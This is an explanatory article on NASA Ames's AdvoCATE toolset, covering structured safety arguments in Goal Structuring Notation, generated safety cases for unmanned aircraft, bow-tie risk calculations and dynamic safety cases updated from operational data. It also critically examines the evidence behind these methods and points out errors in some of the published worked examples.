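# AdvoCATE and dynamic safety cases: NASA Ames's work on structured safety arguments

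## What a safety case is, and how AdvoCATE represents one

AdvoCATE, short for Assurance Case Automation Toolset, is software for building and checking safety cases. Ewen Denney, Ganesh Pai and colleagues developed it at NASA's Ames Research Center, where they needed safety cases for unmanned aircraft. A safety case is a justified argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. The broader term assurance case covers the same kind of argument about any property, such as security or reliability. With Ibrahim Habli of the University of York, Denney and Pai proposed the dynamic safety case, which engineers revise while the system is in operation.

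### What a safety case has to show

Denney and Pai (2022), in *Tool Support for Assurance Case Development*, say a safety case has to demonstrate that the developer has identified and understood the risks and put suitable controls on them, and that processes exist for monitoring whether those controls work. Neither requires zero risk. The word "acceptably" implies a threshold, which somebody (usually a regulator) has to set. The words "given use" and "given environment" limit the conclusion, so an argument about flights over an empty test range does not cover flights over a town.

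The Piper Alpha disaster, on a North Sea oil platform, did much to spread safety cases among hazardous industries. The 1990 report on it recommended them for offshore installations, and the UK Ministry of Defence later wrote them into its safety standard, according to NASA's *New Tool for Developing Safety Assurance Cases* (2020). The nuclear, rail, civil aviation and medical device industries now use safety cases widely. Denney's *Developing Safety and Mission Assurance Cases with AdvoCATE* lists growing American use, including for infusion pumps, nuclear waste disposal and approvals for unmanned aircraft. Denney connects the aviation use with performance-based regulation, in which the regulator fixes the outcome and the applicant shows how the design achieves it. This approach suits new kinds of system, for which nobody yet has the experience to write detailed rules.

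With a checklist, the regulator decides in advance which measures make a system safe, and an inspector confirms that they are present. For a drone with a spare battery, the inspector would only check that the spare is there. In a safety case, the developer has to explain which failures the spare covers and why whatever disables the main battery would not also disable the spare, so a reviewer can disagree with a specific claim.

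The two approaches can coexist, because a prescribed requirement can be one of the claims in a safety case. Denney and Pai label claims in an aircraft argument with the regulations they address, such as the US rule on approach speeds, so that an assessor can find every part of the argument relevant to a rule. The drawback is the amount of work, since one slice of the safety case for a single unmanned aircraft, from the top claim down to the software evidence, has more than 500 elements.

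### The battery example

AdvoCATE presents arguments in the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a diagram notation from the 1990s. According to *Ethical Assurance* (2021), GSN originated at the University of York for safety-critical industries such as traffic management and nuclear power. The GSN standard, as quoted in *Understanding, Implementing, and Supporting Security Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Domains* (2025), defines an assurance case as a "reasoned and compelling argument, supported by a body of evidence".

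The notation has six kinds of node. A goal states a claim, and a strategy states how the argument gets from that claim to smaller ones. Evidence, which the standard calls a solution, points to a test result, an analysis or some other record. Context establishes how to read a claim, an assumption is something the argument takes as given, and a justification explains why a step is reasonable. Authors can mark unfinished goals and strategies as "to be developed".

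Denney and Pai illustrate all six with a small argument about a lithium-polymer (LiPo) battery system. Redrawn as an indented tree, it looks like this:

```
G1  Goal: failures of the LiPo battery system are acceptably tolerated
├── C1  Context: failure modes and effects analysis of the battery
├── S1  Strategy: argue over the identified failure modes
│   ├── J1  Justification: the failure modes characterise the failures
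│   ├── G2  Goal: short circuits are eliminated
│   │   └── E1  Evidence: short circuit analysis
│   └── G3  Goal: thermal runaway is acceptably mitigated  [to be developed]
└── S2  Strategy: argue from redundancy  [to be developed]
    └── A1  Assumption: the spare battery fails independently of the primary
```

The top claim has two strategies beneath it. S1 covers the ways the battery can fail, which engineers have listed in a failure modes and effects analysis. These include a short circuit and thermal runaway, in which overheating causes further heating. An analysis supports the claim about the short circuit, but the claim about thermal runaway has no support yet. S2 is the argument that a spare battery is available if the primary fails. It is also unfinished, and it depends on the assumption that the two batteries fail independently.

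The estimated risk depends heavily on that assumption. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each battery fails on one flight in a thousand. If the failures are independent, both batteries fail on one flight in a million. If a shared cause, such as a fire in the battery bay, disables both on one flight in ten thousand, the risk of losing all power is at least a hundred times higher. GSN can't establish whether the failures are independent, but it puts the assumption in its own box, where a reviewer can find it.

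### The formal definition

Most GSN tools treat such a drawing as a picture. Denney and Pai instead define it as a mathematical object, a labelled graph, so that software can check and transform it. An argument structure is a triple ⟨N, l, →⟩. N is a set of nodes and → is the relation that connects them. The letter l stands for a family of four labelling functions:

- l_t(n) gives the type of node n, one of {s, g, e, a, j, c}, for strategy, goal, evidence, assumption, justification and context.
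- l_d(n) gives its description, which is a string of text.
- l_m(n) gives its metadata, a set of attributes such as the severity and likelihood of a risk.
- l_s(n) gives its status, which is either empty or contains tbd, "to be developed".

The connections must form a finite forest, meaning one or more separate trees. No chain of connections can loop back on itself, and no node can have two parents. A partial argument may have several roots, but a full one has a single root. Five further rules apply:

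1. Every root is a goal. If r is a root, then l_t(r) = g.
2. Connections leave only goals and strategies. If n → m, then l_t(n) ∈ {s, g}.
3. A goal cannot connect to another goal. If n → m and l_t(n) = g, then l_t(m) ∈ {s, e, a, j, c}.
4. A strategy cannot connect to another strategy or to evidence. If n → m and l_t(n) = s, then l_t(m) ∈ {g, a, j, c}.
5. Only goals and strategies can be undeveloped. If tbd ∈ l_s(n), then l_t(n) ∈ {g, s}.

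Rules 3 and 4 together require claims and strategies to alternate, and every item of evidence to sit directly under the claim it is meant to prove. Rule 2 allows nothing beneath an assumption, so an engineer who wants to argue that the two batteries fail independently has to restate A1 as a goal and support it like any other claim.

The following diagram breaks rule 3:

```
G1  Goal: failures of the LiPo battery system are acceptably tolerated
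└── G2  Goal: short circuits are eliminated
    └── E1  Evidence: short circuit analysis
```

Without the strategy, G1 connects directly to G2. The reader can no longer see that short circuits were one item on a list of failure modes, and the justification for arguing from that list has nothing to attach to.

AdvoCATE runs its checks each time the user saves a diagram and sorts the results by severity. Loops, duplicate identifiers and extra roots count as errors by default. Nodes with two parents (two claims may well share one test report) and direct links between goals produce only warnings, because engineers often draw both. Users can change these settings or switch a check off.

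### What the checks establish

A diagram that passes is well formed. The checks are useful in an argument of several hundred nodes, where a circular chain of support or a stray fragment is easy to miss by eye. Users can also write their own checks, such as one that every goal eventually leads to evidence. When Denney and Pai ran that check on part of the safety case for the Swift, an unmanned aircraft at Ames, the argument failed, and the tool listed the goals that did not lead to evidence.

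A safety case can obey the structural rules without being true. With its missing strategy restored, the faulty diagram above reads G1, S1, G2, E1. It now obeys all five rules, and every goal in it leads to evidence. But it is a worse safety case than the original, because it omits thermal runaway and the spare battery. It still passes the completeness check that the original fails, and AdvoCATE's count of undeveloped claims drops from one in three to none. An engineer who read the failure analysis would notice the missing failure mode, but a structural check can't detect it because it examines only the graph.

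This limit exists because Denney and Pai place almost no constraints on the text inside a node, so that people can write in ordinary language. Other researchers have tried writing the claims in formal logic. *Trusta* (2023), which takes up that work, objects that assurance cases are mostly natural language, so nobody can demonstrate that a claim follows from its subclaims. The objection is fair for the structural checks. But even with formal logic, someone would still have to judge whether the formal premises match the actual battery.

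People still have to make that judgement. In Denney and Pai's method, reviewers look for fallacies, counter-evidence and assurance deficits, which are gaps in knowledge that lower confidence in a claim. They describe existing techniques for evaluating arguments as largely human work. Users can check somewhat more than an argument's shape with the metadata. For instance, they can search for claims about high risks that lack a particular kind of evidence, but the results are only as reliable as the labels that authors have attached.

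### Origin, funding and availability

Denney, Pai and Pohl introduced the tool in *AdvoCATE* (2012). Engineers already had several editors for safety cases, but they had to build the arguments largely by hand, which was slow and costly. Denney and colleagues wanted software to assemble parts of the argument automatically. They built AdvoCATE on Eclipse, a widely used programming platform, and enabled it to exchange files with three existing safety case tools. The first version could merge in argument fragments generated from formal verification, which mathematically proves properties of software. Later versions could also fill in reusable argument templates, called patterns.

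The developers worked at Ames as contractors. The 2012 paper lists their employer as SGT, and by 2020 Denney and Pai were with KBR Wyle Services. The *Tool Support* article, first published in a journal in 2018 (NASA's copy is dated 2022), acknowledges funding from NASA's Safe Autonomous Systems Operations project. According to NASA's *AdvoCATE* web page, which names ten contributors, the US defence research agency DARPA also paid for part of the work through its Assured Autonomy programme.

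NASA announced the tool to a wider audience in September 2020. By then it covered hazard analysis, requirements and evidence management as well as arguments. Companies making aircraft, self-driving cars and medical devices had asked for copies, and the team had briefed the US aviation and nuclear regulators. Denney acknowledged in NASA's article that the developers had written safety cases but had no personal experience of evaluating them, and needed insight from people who did. NASA's *AdvoCATE User Guide* (2022) is meant for experienced developers of assurance cases and does not teach the method.

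Anyone who wants AdvoCATE has to ask for it. Brat (2025), in *Ames Autonomous Systems Assurance*, lists it as open source but gives Denney's email address instead of a link to public code, which most of the other open-source tools on the list have. The Safety Critical Systems Club's *Tools*, a directory last updated in May 2025, also refers readers to Denney. Brat names Boeing, British universities, the Federal Aviation Administration and DARPA in a table of the tool's reach, but doesn't say how each uses it.

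Development of AdvoCATE continued into the period that Brat's slides cover, with an extension for using safety cases during operations. But the slides come from the closing workshop of a NASA research challenge and announce no further version. There is little evidence about development in 2026. *SafeDSE* (2026), an October paper on the automated design of safety-critical systems, still describes AdvoCATE among the tools for producing safety arguments. This shows that researchers know the tool, but not whether anyone at Ames is still extending it.

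## Generating safety arguments for unmanned aircraft

Much of a large safety case is repetitive. For each hazard, engineers claim to have controlled it, name the measure they used, and claim that the aircraft meets the safety requirement behind that measure. Denney and Pai wrote down the repeated reasoning once, as an argument pattern, and built AdvoCATE to fill the pattern with data from the engineers' tables.

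### Filling in a pattern

An argument pattern is a template with parameters in place of a finished argument's specific details. Each parameter has a name and a type, so `{h1 :: string}` stands for a hazard described in text. Patterns also allow constructions that finished arguments do not. A link can repeat, giving one branch per cause, and a goal can have alternative strategies. A pattern can also loop, because a hazard may break down into smaller hazards that break down again. Every loop needs an exit so that the tool can finish.

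This is a slightly simplified version of the pattern for hazards to the Swift, the unmanned aircraft at Ames:

```
Goal: hazard {h1 :: string} is mitigated
├── Strategy: argue over lower-level hazards  [loops back to the top goal]
├── Strategy: argue over causes and modes
│   ├── Goal: hazard cause {c1 :: string} is managed
│   └── Goal: hazard mode {m1 :: string} is managed
└── Strategy: argue by mitigation {m2 :: string}  [also available under causes and modes]
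    └── Goal: safety requirement {r1 :: string} holds
```

The data came from a hazard analysis of the aircraft's functions. This excerpt covers two of the ways in which a flight-critical system could fail:

| Hazard | Cause | Mode | Mitigation | Safety requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of Bank A | Electrical overload | | Wire sizing | RG2.1.7: wires bear the rated load plus a margin |
| Loss of Bank A | Mechanical decoupling | | Fastener design | RF.166: all fasteners have locking mechanisms |
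| Loss of Bank A | Mechanical decoupling | | Pre-flight checks | PF1.5: the checklist covers fastener installation |
| Switch failure | | Stuck open | | |

Before AdvoCATE can use such a table, someone has to map its columns to the pattern's parameters. The result is what Denney and Pai call a P-table. Each row gives the values for one path through the pattern, plus a join point, which is the place where the new fragment attaches to the argument built so far. The tool works down the rows, filling in a fragment and attaching it each time. From the rows above it produces the following:

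```
Goal: hazard "loss of Bank A" is mitigated
└── Strategy: argue over causes and modes
    ├── Goal: hazard cause "electrical overload" is managed
    │   └── Strategy: wire sizing
    │       └── Goal: safety requirement RG2.1.7 holds
    └── Goal: hazard mode "mechanical decoupling" is managed
        ├── Strategy: fastener design
        │   └── Goal: safety requirement RG.166 holds
        └── Strategy: pre-flight checks
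            └── Goal: safety requirement PF1.5 holds

Goal: hazard "switch failure" is mitigated
└── Strategy: argue over causes and modes
    └── Goal: hazard mode "stuck open" is managed
```

The last goal in the diagram has nothing beneath it because the excerpt lists no mitigation for a switch that sticks open, so a reviewer can see the gap.

The bottom goal of the first pattern, the claim that a safety requirement holds, is the top goal of a second pattern, so the argument fragments generated from the two fit together. The second pattern breaks the requirement into smaller ones and connects them to evidence through verification methods, such as tests. Colleagues at Ames instantiated patterns using a model of a twin-engine transport aircraft with over 500 requirements, and obtained an argument of more than 2,000 nodes. When a requirement or test result changes, engineers can regenerate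 the affected argument.

### The Swift's autopilot

AdvoCATE can also take data from a program that proves properties of software. One part of the Swift's argument begins with the hazard of the nose pitching down unexpectedly during landing. It works down through the avionics to the claim that the autopilot has correct code for controlling the ailerons, the hinged surfaces that roll the aircraft.

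A theorem prover cannot work with that informal claim, so the user selects "Formalize" from a menu and fills in a form. AdvoCATE then places a formal requirement beneath the claim. In this case, the requirement is that a particular program variable holds the desired aileron setting.

The user then calls AUTOCERT, a tool that analyses source code without running it. Denney and Pai describe its two phases in *Evidence Arguments for Using Formal Methods in Software Certification*. AUTOCERT first infers invariants, which are statements that hold whenever the program reaches a given point, and uses them to generate verification conditions. These are logical formulas that must be true for the code to meet the requirement. In the second phase, an automated theorem prover tries to prove each formula.

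For the aileron requirement, AUTOCERT started at line 542 of the autopilot code. It produced two verification conditions, which the theorem prover SPASS proved. AUTOCERT also had to establish that another variable holds the error in the aircraft's roll. It traced this property to line 538 and broke it down in the same way.

AdvoCATE converts AUTOCERT's output into a P-table, fills a pattern that mirrors this style of reasoning, and attaches the result beneath the formal requirement:

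```
Goal: the aileron controller is implemented correctly
└── Strategy: argue by formalization
    ├── Goal: the output variable holds the desired aileron setting
    │   └── Strategy: decompose the property at line 542
    │       ├── Goal: verification condition 1 holds    [proved by SPASS]
    │       ├── Goal: verification condition 2 holds    [proved by SPASS]
    │       └── Goal: the roll error variable holds the roll error  [decomposed further]
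    ├── Goal: the formalization of the output variable is valid     [outside the proof]
    └── Goal: the formal requirement matches the informal one       [outside the proof]
```

The proof's main gaps are the two claims marked as outside it. If an engineer formalized the wrong requirement, SPASS could prove every condition and the controller could still be wrong. The argument also assumes that the altitude variable represents the current altitude, and that the autopilot has received and recognized the command to land. The proofs use axioms about control systems, which engineers may accept as given, inspect, or test against an executable model. The pattern has a branch for human inspection of requirements that AUTOCERT can't break down.

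A correct implementation of a bad design would also pass. Elsewhere in the argument, a review by the aircraft's designers supports the formula for the wing's angle of attack, and wind tunnel data support the calibration of the airspeed probe.

Showing the whole proof as a branch of the argument lets a reviewer trace a requirement down to a line of code and see which assumptions the proof relies on. Engineers usually attach a proof as a single item of evidence instead. Denney and Pai object that this gives a reviewer little basis for judging whether the tool's output is trustworthy or relevant. Including the full branch makes the diagram much larger, and proof steps account for part of the 500-element slice of the Swift's case.

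### The detect-and-avoid case

AdvoCATE can keep large arguments readable by dividing them into modules or hiding parts of them. Denney and Pai demonstrate both on the safety case for a ground-based detect-and-avoid system, which uses radar to find other aircraft and fixed procedures to keep unmanned aircraft out of their way. The system was for MIZOPEX, a NASA study of Arctic sea ice that ended in late 2013. *Assuring Ground-Based Detect and Avoid for UAS Operations*, a 2014 conference paper by Denney, Pai and colleagues, describes how they obtained permission for the mission.

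The aircraft had to cross a 17-nautical-mile corridor running north from Oliktok Point, Alaska. American rules called for human observers, on the ground or in a chase plane, to watch for other traffic. Because of the Arctic weather and the location, the team chose an air-defence radar instead, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) required a safety case for the substitution.

The radar had to give an aircraft halfway along the corridor enough warning to get out. Flying the 8 nautical miles to the end at 70 knots takes 411 seconds, and the team allowed another 30 seconds for a turn. The team assumed a worst case of an intruder at 250 knots, which would cover 30.65 nautical miles in that time. With a one-mile margin, the team had to watch for traffic within 31.65 nautical miles of each end of the corridor. The manufacturer gave the radar's range as 40.5 nautical miles, but flight tests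 showed 33. The radar also stood at the southern end, so it could not cover all the airspace around the northern end. The team's main precaution was to let aircraft enter the corridor only after the radar display operator had watched the airspace and found it clear.

The team identified five classes of hazards created by replacing observers with radar, and 26 scenarios that could end in a midair collision. They rated the remaining risk from a loss of radar as "High / Medium", although their scheme treated high risks as unacceptable.

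The FAA approved the safety case and authorised the flights. As far as Denney and colleagues knew, this was the first approval of ground-based detect-and-avoid for civil unmanned aircraft in US airspace. But the approved document was a report in the FAA's preferred format. Some of the team proposed the GSN argument in the conference paper as an alternative. They believed it would be easier to understand, but acknowledged that this needed more research. The approval is therefore evidence for the team's safety analysis, but little evidence for AdvoCATE or its diagrams.

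In the modular version of the argument, separate modules cover detection, avoidance and the hazards introduced by the radar system. The avoidance module relies on another module for the phases of flight, such as take-off and entry into the corridor. When one module depends on a claim in another, its author inserts an "away goal", a node that repeats the claim and names the module containing it. The modular structure is meant to let several groups work at once and to limit how far a change in one module affects the rest.

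Hierarchical nodes fold part of an argument into a single node that the user can open or close. Denney and Pai folded a chain of reasoning about the operators' avoidance procedures into one strategy node. AdvoCATE treats a folded node as undeveloped if anything inside it is undeveloped, so that an author can't hide missing evidence by folding part of the argument.

### Bow ties and the risk calculation

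An argument can give good reasons for trusting each safety measure without showing how much risk remains when several fail. The MIZOPEX team had little data on air traffic and rated likelihoods in words, from "frequent" to "extremely improbable". For later cases the researchers added bow tie diagrams, which aviation regulators already used. These diagrams run from causes through a hazard to its consequences and show the barriers on each path.

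Clothier, Denney and Pai (2017), in *Making a Risk Informed Safety Case for Small Unmanned Aircraft System Operations*, explain the combination using NASA's trials of a traffic management system for small drones. The drones flew beyond their pilots' sight over a sparsely populated part of California's Central Valley, close to several small airports. Simplified, one bow tie looks like this:

```
Threat: another aircraft enters the area
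   → surveillance → avoidance manoeuvres → flight abort → LOSS OF SAFE SEPARATION

Threat: a drone leaves the area
   → emergency procedures → LOSS OF SAFE SEPARATION

LOSS OF SAFE SEPARATION → pilots' safety actions → midair collision
```

One operation may need many such diagrams, and different hazards can lead to the same accident. Engineers who analyzed each diagram separately and added up the results could count a shared path twice. AdvoCATE therefore combines the events and barriers in a single model, called the safety architecture, from which it can extract individual views.

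Denney and Pai (2017), in *Technology and Tool Development to Support Safety and Mission Assurance*, define residual risk as the probability of a consequence multiplied by its severity. The probability of a path combines the probability of the threat with the integrity of each barrier, meaning the probability that the barrier does its job. If p is the probability of the threat, I₁, I₂ and so on are the barrier integrities, and all the failures are independent, then:

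```
P(path) = p × (1 − I₁) × (1 − I₂) × ...
P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)
```

The second line combines two paths to the same event without counting their overlap twice.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that another aircraft enters the area on one flight in 100, and that the two barriers against it have integrities of 0.9 and 0.99. That path leads to a loss of separation on one flight in 100,000. Suppose also that the drone strays on one flight in 1,000, and that a single barrier with an integrity of 0.9 guards against the consequences. That path leads to one on one flight in 10,000. Straying is rarer but contributes ten times as much risk, so a second barrier there would help most. If pilots then prevent nine out of ten collisions, the overall probability of a collision is about 1.1 in 100,000 flights.

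The result of such a calculation is evidence for the claim that the operation has reduced the risk of collision to an acceptable level. A parallel branch of the argument gives the reasons each barrier should work. The assumption that the barriers fail independently also needs justification. Clothier and colleagues justify it for surveillance and avoidance on four grounds, including an analysis of common causes of failure and the use of different sources of data. As with the spare battery, a shared cause could defeat both barriers. If pilots learn from the radar when to turn, for example, a radar failure disables both surveillance and avoidance.

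The calculation is only as accurate as the threat probabilities and barrier integrities it uses. Clothier and colleagues describe bow ties as inherently qualitative, and warn that a simple numerical model loses accuracy and adds uncertainty. They recommend structured arguments mainly where numbers are hard to obtain or a barrier is critical.

The drone trials roughly followed that division of labour. Bow ties supplied the key risk assessments, and structured arguments covered the critical barriers, for which the FAA wanted more assurance. The FAA approved the flights. That approval is better evidence for the method than MIZOPEX, because the FAA's evaluation included structured arguments.

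The researchers also used the approach to derive airworthiness requirements for an unmanned rotorcraft. In *Argument-Based Airworthiness Assurance of Small UAS*, Denney and Pai consider these requirements together with restrictions on where and how the aircraft flies. In 2017 the researchers had funding to compare NASA's guidance on safety cases with the software assurance records of BioSentinel, an Ames mission, using AdvoCATE to support the work.

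### Evidence on automation

Denney and Pai hypothesize that automation will reduce the time and effort needed to create arguments, and make ill-formed or inadequate ones less likely. They mostly report the arguments' sizes, such as the 2,000 nodes for the transport aircraft. Drawing that many nodes by hand would clearly take a long time, but a fair comparison would also count the hours spent writing patterns, preparing tables and connecting outside tools. The hazard pattern above fits the Swift's tables, and a project with a different form of table needs its own pattern and mapping. The developers also had to write the connection to AUTOCERT into AdvoCATE's code. As evidence of an overall saving, Denney and Pai rely on their experience with real safety cases and on feedback from other NASA projects.

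They have a stronger case on ill-formed arguments, since the instantiation algorithm produces well-formed ones by design. Inadequate arguments are harder to prevent, because the tool copies whatever is in the table. The published Swift example contains two such errors. The hazard table lists mechanical decoupling as a cause, but the generated argument calls it a hazard mode, and requirement RF.166 has become RG.166. Both errors were already in the P-table, and a type check would not have caught them because all the pattern's parameters are plain text. These errors are minor, but a missing hazard could go undetected in the same way.

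### Evidence on safety cases

Doubts about automation are part of a wider doubt about whether safety cases work. Habli, who worked with Denney and Pai on the dynamic safety case, has raised this doubt. In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins conclude that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases improve safety or use money and effort better than the alternatives. They regard reports of successful large projects as little more than detailed anecdotes. The main review of whether assurance cases work, by Rinehart and colleagues for NASA, relied on published literature and interviews.

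Leveson argued that safety cases may do harm even if their cost is ignored. Habli and colleagues take seriously the risk of confirmation bias, in which people who set out to show that a system is safe overlook signs that it isn't. Wassyng and colleagues favoured detailed standards written for each industry. Habli and colleagues also suggest that safety cases may be useful partly because engineers have to think about their system as they write them. Automation could therefore remove some of the benefit, although researchers often treat the manual work as a weakness.

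Habli and colleagues also reply to the criticism that few safety methods have good evidence behind them, because accidents are rare and no company will build the same system twice for an experiment. They add that some objections rest on false premises, such as the idea that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development. They also note that practitioners often think well of the method and that there are plausible reasons why it should work. These replies explain why the evidence is thin but don't strengthen it. The FAA's approvals show that a regulator found the cases acceptable, but not that another method would have been less safe.

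AdvoCATE's developers can partly answer objections to automation, because people still carry out the hazard analysis and choose the mitigations. The tool then turns the results into a diagram. Researchers could study whether engineers learn much from making the diagram themselves.

Habli and colleagues outline a study that would compare a GSN safety case for aircraft software with a detailed hazard log and with the documents that the aviation software standard DO-178C requires. Researchers would use interviews, surveys and observation to assess engineers' understanding of how software failures contribute to hazards, and would then count safety events over five years of operation. Habli and colleagues suggest that a more rigorous argument might make little difference for a familiar system such as wheel brakes, but might reduce safety events for a new one such as autonomous taxiing. They acknowledge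 that the study would be expensive, and consider observing real projects more practical.

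## Dynamic safety cases: updating the argument from operational data

A regulator approves a safety case based on what engineers know before the system enters service. Later, air traffic may grow or operators may change how they use the system, and the approved argument may no longer match actual operations. Denney told NASA in 2020 that people traditionally treat a safety case as static, but he thought engineers should update it as they learn more about the hazards and how well their precautions work.

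This ambition is older than AdvoCATE. Kelly, who introduced GSN, presented the notation as a way to manage safety cases throughout a system's life. According to Diemert's doctoral dissertation, *Confidence in Dynamic Assurance Cases* (2026), engineers in practice mostly prepared the case at the end of a project to support the decision to deploy, and did not necessarily maintain it afterwards.

### The 2015 proposal

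Denney, Pai and Habli (2015), in *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance*, proposed a way to put the older idea into practice. A dynamic safety case is linked to operational data and has planned rules for revising it when the data change. The aim is proactive safety management, which means acting on signs of rising risk before an accident. The proposal has four attributes:

- Continuity: assurance carries on for as long as the system operates.
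- Proactivity: engineers look for early signs of trouble.
- Computability: software can calculate the current level of confidence from data.
- Updatability: engineers or software can revise the argument when the data change.

The work follows a cycle of four steps. Engineers identify the assurance deficits that could undermine the argument, monitor data that bear on them, analyse what the data mean for confidence in each claim, and respond by changing the system or the safety case. Besides the argument itself, this requires monitors, a measure of confidence, and update rules that pair a condition with an action. In plain English, the two sample rules are:

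```
IF   traffic density is no longer below the assumed limit
THEN remove the branch of the argument that relies on that assumption

IF   confidence in a claim falls below a set level
THEN assign an engineer to inspect the evidence behind the claim
```

The traffic rule is easy to automate, but the hardest question is whether the remaining branches still support the top claim after software removes one. The removed branch might have been the argument that collisions are unlikely because few aircraft use the area. AdvoCATE's structural checks can't settle that question. Under the inspection rule, an engineer makes that judgement.

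Denney and Pai also later pointed out that a failed claim shows engineers which part of the argument to change, but not how much more dangerous the system has become. Much of their subsequent work is about calculating that increase in risk.

### Updates during and between missions

Three activities are easy to confuse, because all of them use operational data:

| Activity | When it happens | Example for a taxiing aircraft |
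|---|---|---|
| Assessing risk during a mission | Moment by moment | Stop the aircraft if it is probably straying from the centreline |
| Revising risk between missions | After a batch of operations | Recalculate the chance of leaving the runway |
| Revising the argument | At planned points between missions | Replace a claim that the data no longer support |

The example comes from TaxiNet, a system that steers an unmanned aircraft along a runway. A camera on the wing films the runway, and a neural network of about 100 layers estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading angle. A conventional controller uses these estimates to steer. The main danger considered is a lateral runway overrun, in which the aircraft runs off the side of the runway.

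Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2020), in *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems*, developed a way to calculate, during a mission, the probability that the aircraft is within 2 metres of the centreline. Earlier work had shown that unusual images can mislead the network, so their statistical model combines the network's estimates with the camera image, the aircraft's recent position and a check for such images. The model divides the runway's width into nine bands and adds up the probabilities of the seven bands within the limit. It can also forecast a short way ahead. They tested it in a commercial flight simulator, in clear and overcast weather and at different times of day.

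When the inputs differ from the data used to build the model, the model spreads the probability evenly over the nine bands. Asaadi and colleagues count this as an advantage, since an even spread expresses ignorance. But seven of the nine bands are within the limit, so even with no useful information, the model would give a 78% probability that the aircraft is within it. A threshold for stopping the aircraft would have to be higher than that.

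Asaadi and colleagues thought it made more sense to revise the argument between missions, because its main purpose is to convince people. *Dynamic Assurance Cases*, a set of slides by Denney, Menzies and Pai (2023), does describe a limited form of live update. Engineers attach a condition to an item of evidence, for example that a monitor has received a signal for the last three time steps. AdvoCATE then colours the evidence and the claims above it green, orange or red. Under the strict version of the rules, one red claim turns its parent red. The colours show where support has weakened, but the argument's structure stays the same.

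The slides also give a counting rule for revising risk between missions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hazardous event occurred in 5 of 100 simulated runs. Engineers would expect two such events in the next 40 missions. If they see two or fewer, they keep the estimate of 5%. If they see three, they raise it to 8/140, or 5.7%, and recalculate the probability of an accident. If that probability rises but stays below the target level of safety (the highest acceptable probability of a harmful outcome per unit of operation), the operator can improve the barriers or accept the risk. If it exceeds the target, Denney and colleagues generally advise stopping operations and reassessing the design.

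### Practical drift and safety indicators

Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, replaced the counting rule with a Bayesian one. Their main concern was practical drift, the gradual, unnoticed rise in risk as operating practice departs from what the regulator approved. An airport that wants to move more aircraft might let the neural network keep control longer before a backup takes over. If nothing goes wrong, the operators may relax something else. Denney and Pai compare this to keeping up with traffic that is over the speed limit, which is not always unsafe but is generally riskier.

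Denney and Pai use "dynamic assurance" to mean continued, justified confidence that the risk remains consistent with the approved baseline. Other researchers use the term for systems that trade safety against performance as they run. Denney and Pai warn that such trade-offs may be the start of practical drift.

To detect drift, engineers define safety indicators. Each is a measured quantity with a threshold and a stated period or number of operations over which they judge it, such as "at most one lateral overrun in a million taxi operations". Because overruns are so rare, engineers also define indicators for barriers. AdvoCATE links each indicator to the events, barriers and claims it concerns.

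The indicators and the argument have to match, or engineers could monitor quantities that no claim depends on. Denney and Pai outline a formal test. Let F be an operation that extracts the indicators from an argument, and G one that builds a skeleton argument from a set of indicators. They require two things:

```
G then F:  indicators → skeleton argument → the same indicators
F then G:  argument → indicators → a skeleton that the argument refines
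```

The first condition requires the argument to cover every indicator and add no others. The second lets the full argument contain more reasoning than the skeleton. The outline does not yet cover changes to the safety architecture, such as replacing one barrier with another.

### A worked example

Denney and Pai's illustrative figures are for an aircraft taxiing at 25 knots at dusk, on a wet runway with low visibility. A simplified bow tie looks like this:

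```
Threat: the centreline markings are obscured
   → perception failover and other barriers → TOO FAR FROM CENTRELINE

Threat: the controller steers the aircraft off course
   → other barriers → TOO FAR FROM CENTRELINE

TOO FAR FROM CENTRELINE → emergency braking → lateral runway overrun
```

Perception failover disengages the neural network when the aircraft strays too far or for too long. It worked in 24 of 32 tests, so its barrier integrity starts at 0.75. After deployment, operators relax it to make better use of the runway. Over the next ten operations, it violates its original requirement four times. The update adds the new results to the old ones:

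```
Before:  24 / 32 = 0.75
After:   (24 + 6) / (32 + 10) = 30 / 42 ≈ 0.714
```

The addition follows from Bayes' theorem. Denney and Pai represent the engineers' knowledge of the integrity p by the distribution Beta(24, 8), whose density is proportional to p²³(1 − p)⁷. The likelihood of six successes and four failures is proportional to p⁶(1 − p)⁴. Multiplying the two gives p²⁹(1 − p)¹¹, which corresponds to Beta(30, 12), whose mean is 30/42.

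The four failures also count as four occasions when the markings were obscured, which raises the estimated probability of obscured markings from 10/200 to 14/210. The second column below shows the results of propagating both changes through the safety architecture. The third column also includes a later relaxation of emergency braking.

| | Approved baseline | Failover relaxed | Braking also relaxed |
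|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity of perception failover | 0.75 | 0.714 | 0.714 |
| Probability of obscured markings | 0.05 | 0.067 | 0.067 |
| Overruns per 100,000 operations | 1.60 | 2.39 | 24 |
| Risk category | 4D (low) | 4D (low) | 4C (medium) |

Dividing 2.39 by 1.60 gives a risk ratio of 1.49. The risk category has not changed, so an operator who watched only the category would miss the 49% increase. Denney and Pai suggest plotting the ratio over time and using its slope as an indicator of drift.

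Most of this increase comes from the markings. On that path, the probability of obscured markings rises by a third, while the probability that the failover fails rises by 14%. Denney and Pai distinguish practical drift, which results from changes within the system, from changes in its environment, but their risk ratio here combines the two.

The example also assumes that the failover had to act in all ten operations but that the markings were obscured in only four, even though obscured markings trigger the failover. If the failover had to act only four times, it failed every time, and its integrity should be 24/36, or 0.67. If it had to act ten times, the probability of obscured markings should be 20/210, or 0.095. Either correction makes the increase in risk larger.

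In the second relaxation, operators let the aircraft stray further before emergency braking begins, and the integrity of the braking falls to about 0.96, meaning it fails about four times in 100. The probability of an overrun rises tenfold, so the braking must previously have failed only about four times in 1,000. Denney and Pai conclude that the operation now breaches its target, even if nobody has seen an overrun. They give a risk ratio of about 10 relative to the first relaxation, but the ratio is 15 relative to the approved baseline.

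The approved baseline does not fit the stated target either. Denney and Pai use a target of one overrun in a million taxi operations and assume that the baseline meets it, but 1.60 in 100,000 is 16 times higher. They also give an indicator for these conditions alone. If a tenth of all operations take place in them, the limit is one overrun in 100,000 such operations, which the baseline also exceeds. This scenario would then cause 1.6 overruns per million operations even if all other operations were free of risk. The example still shows how to calculate a change in risk.

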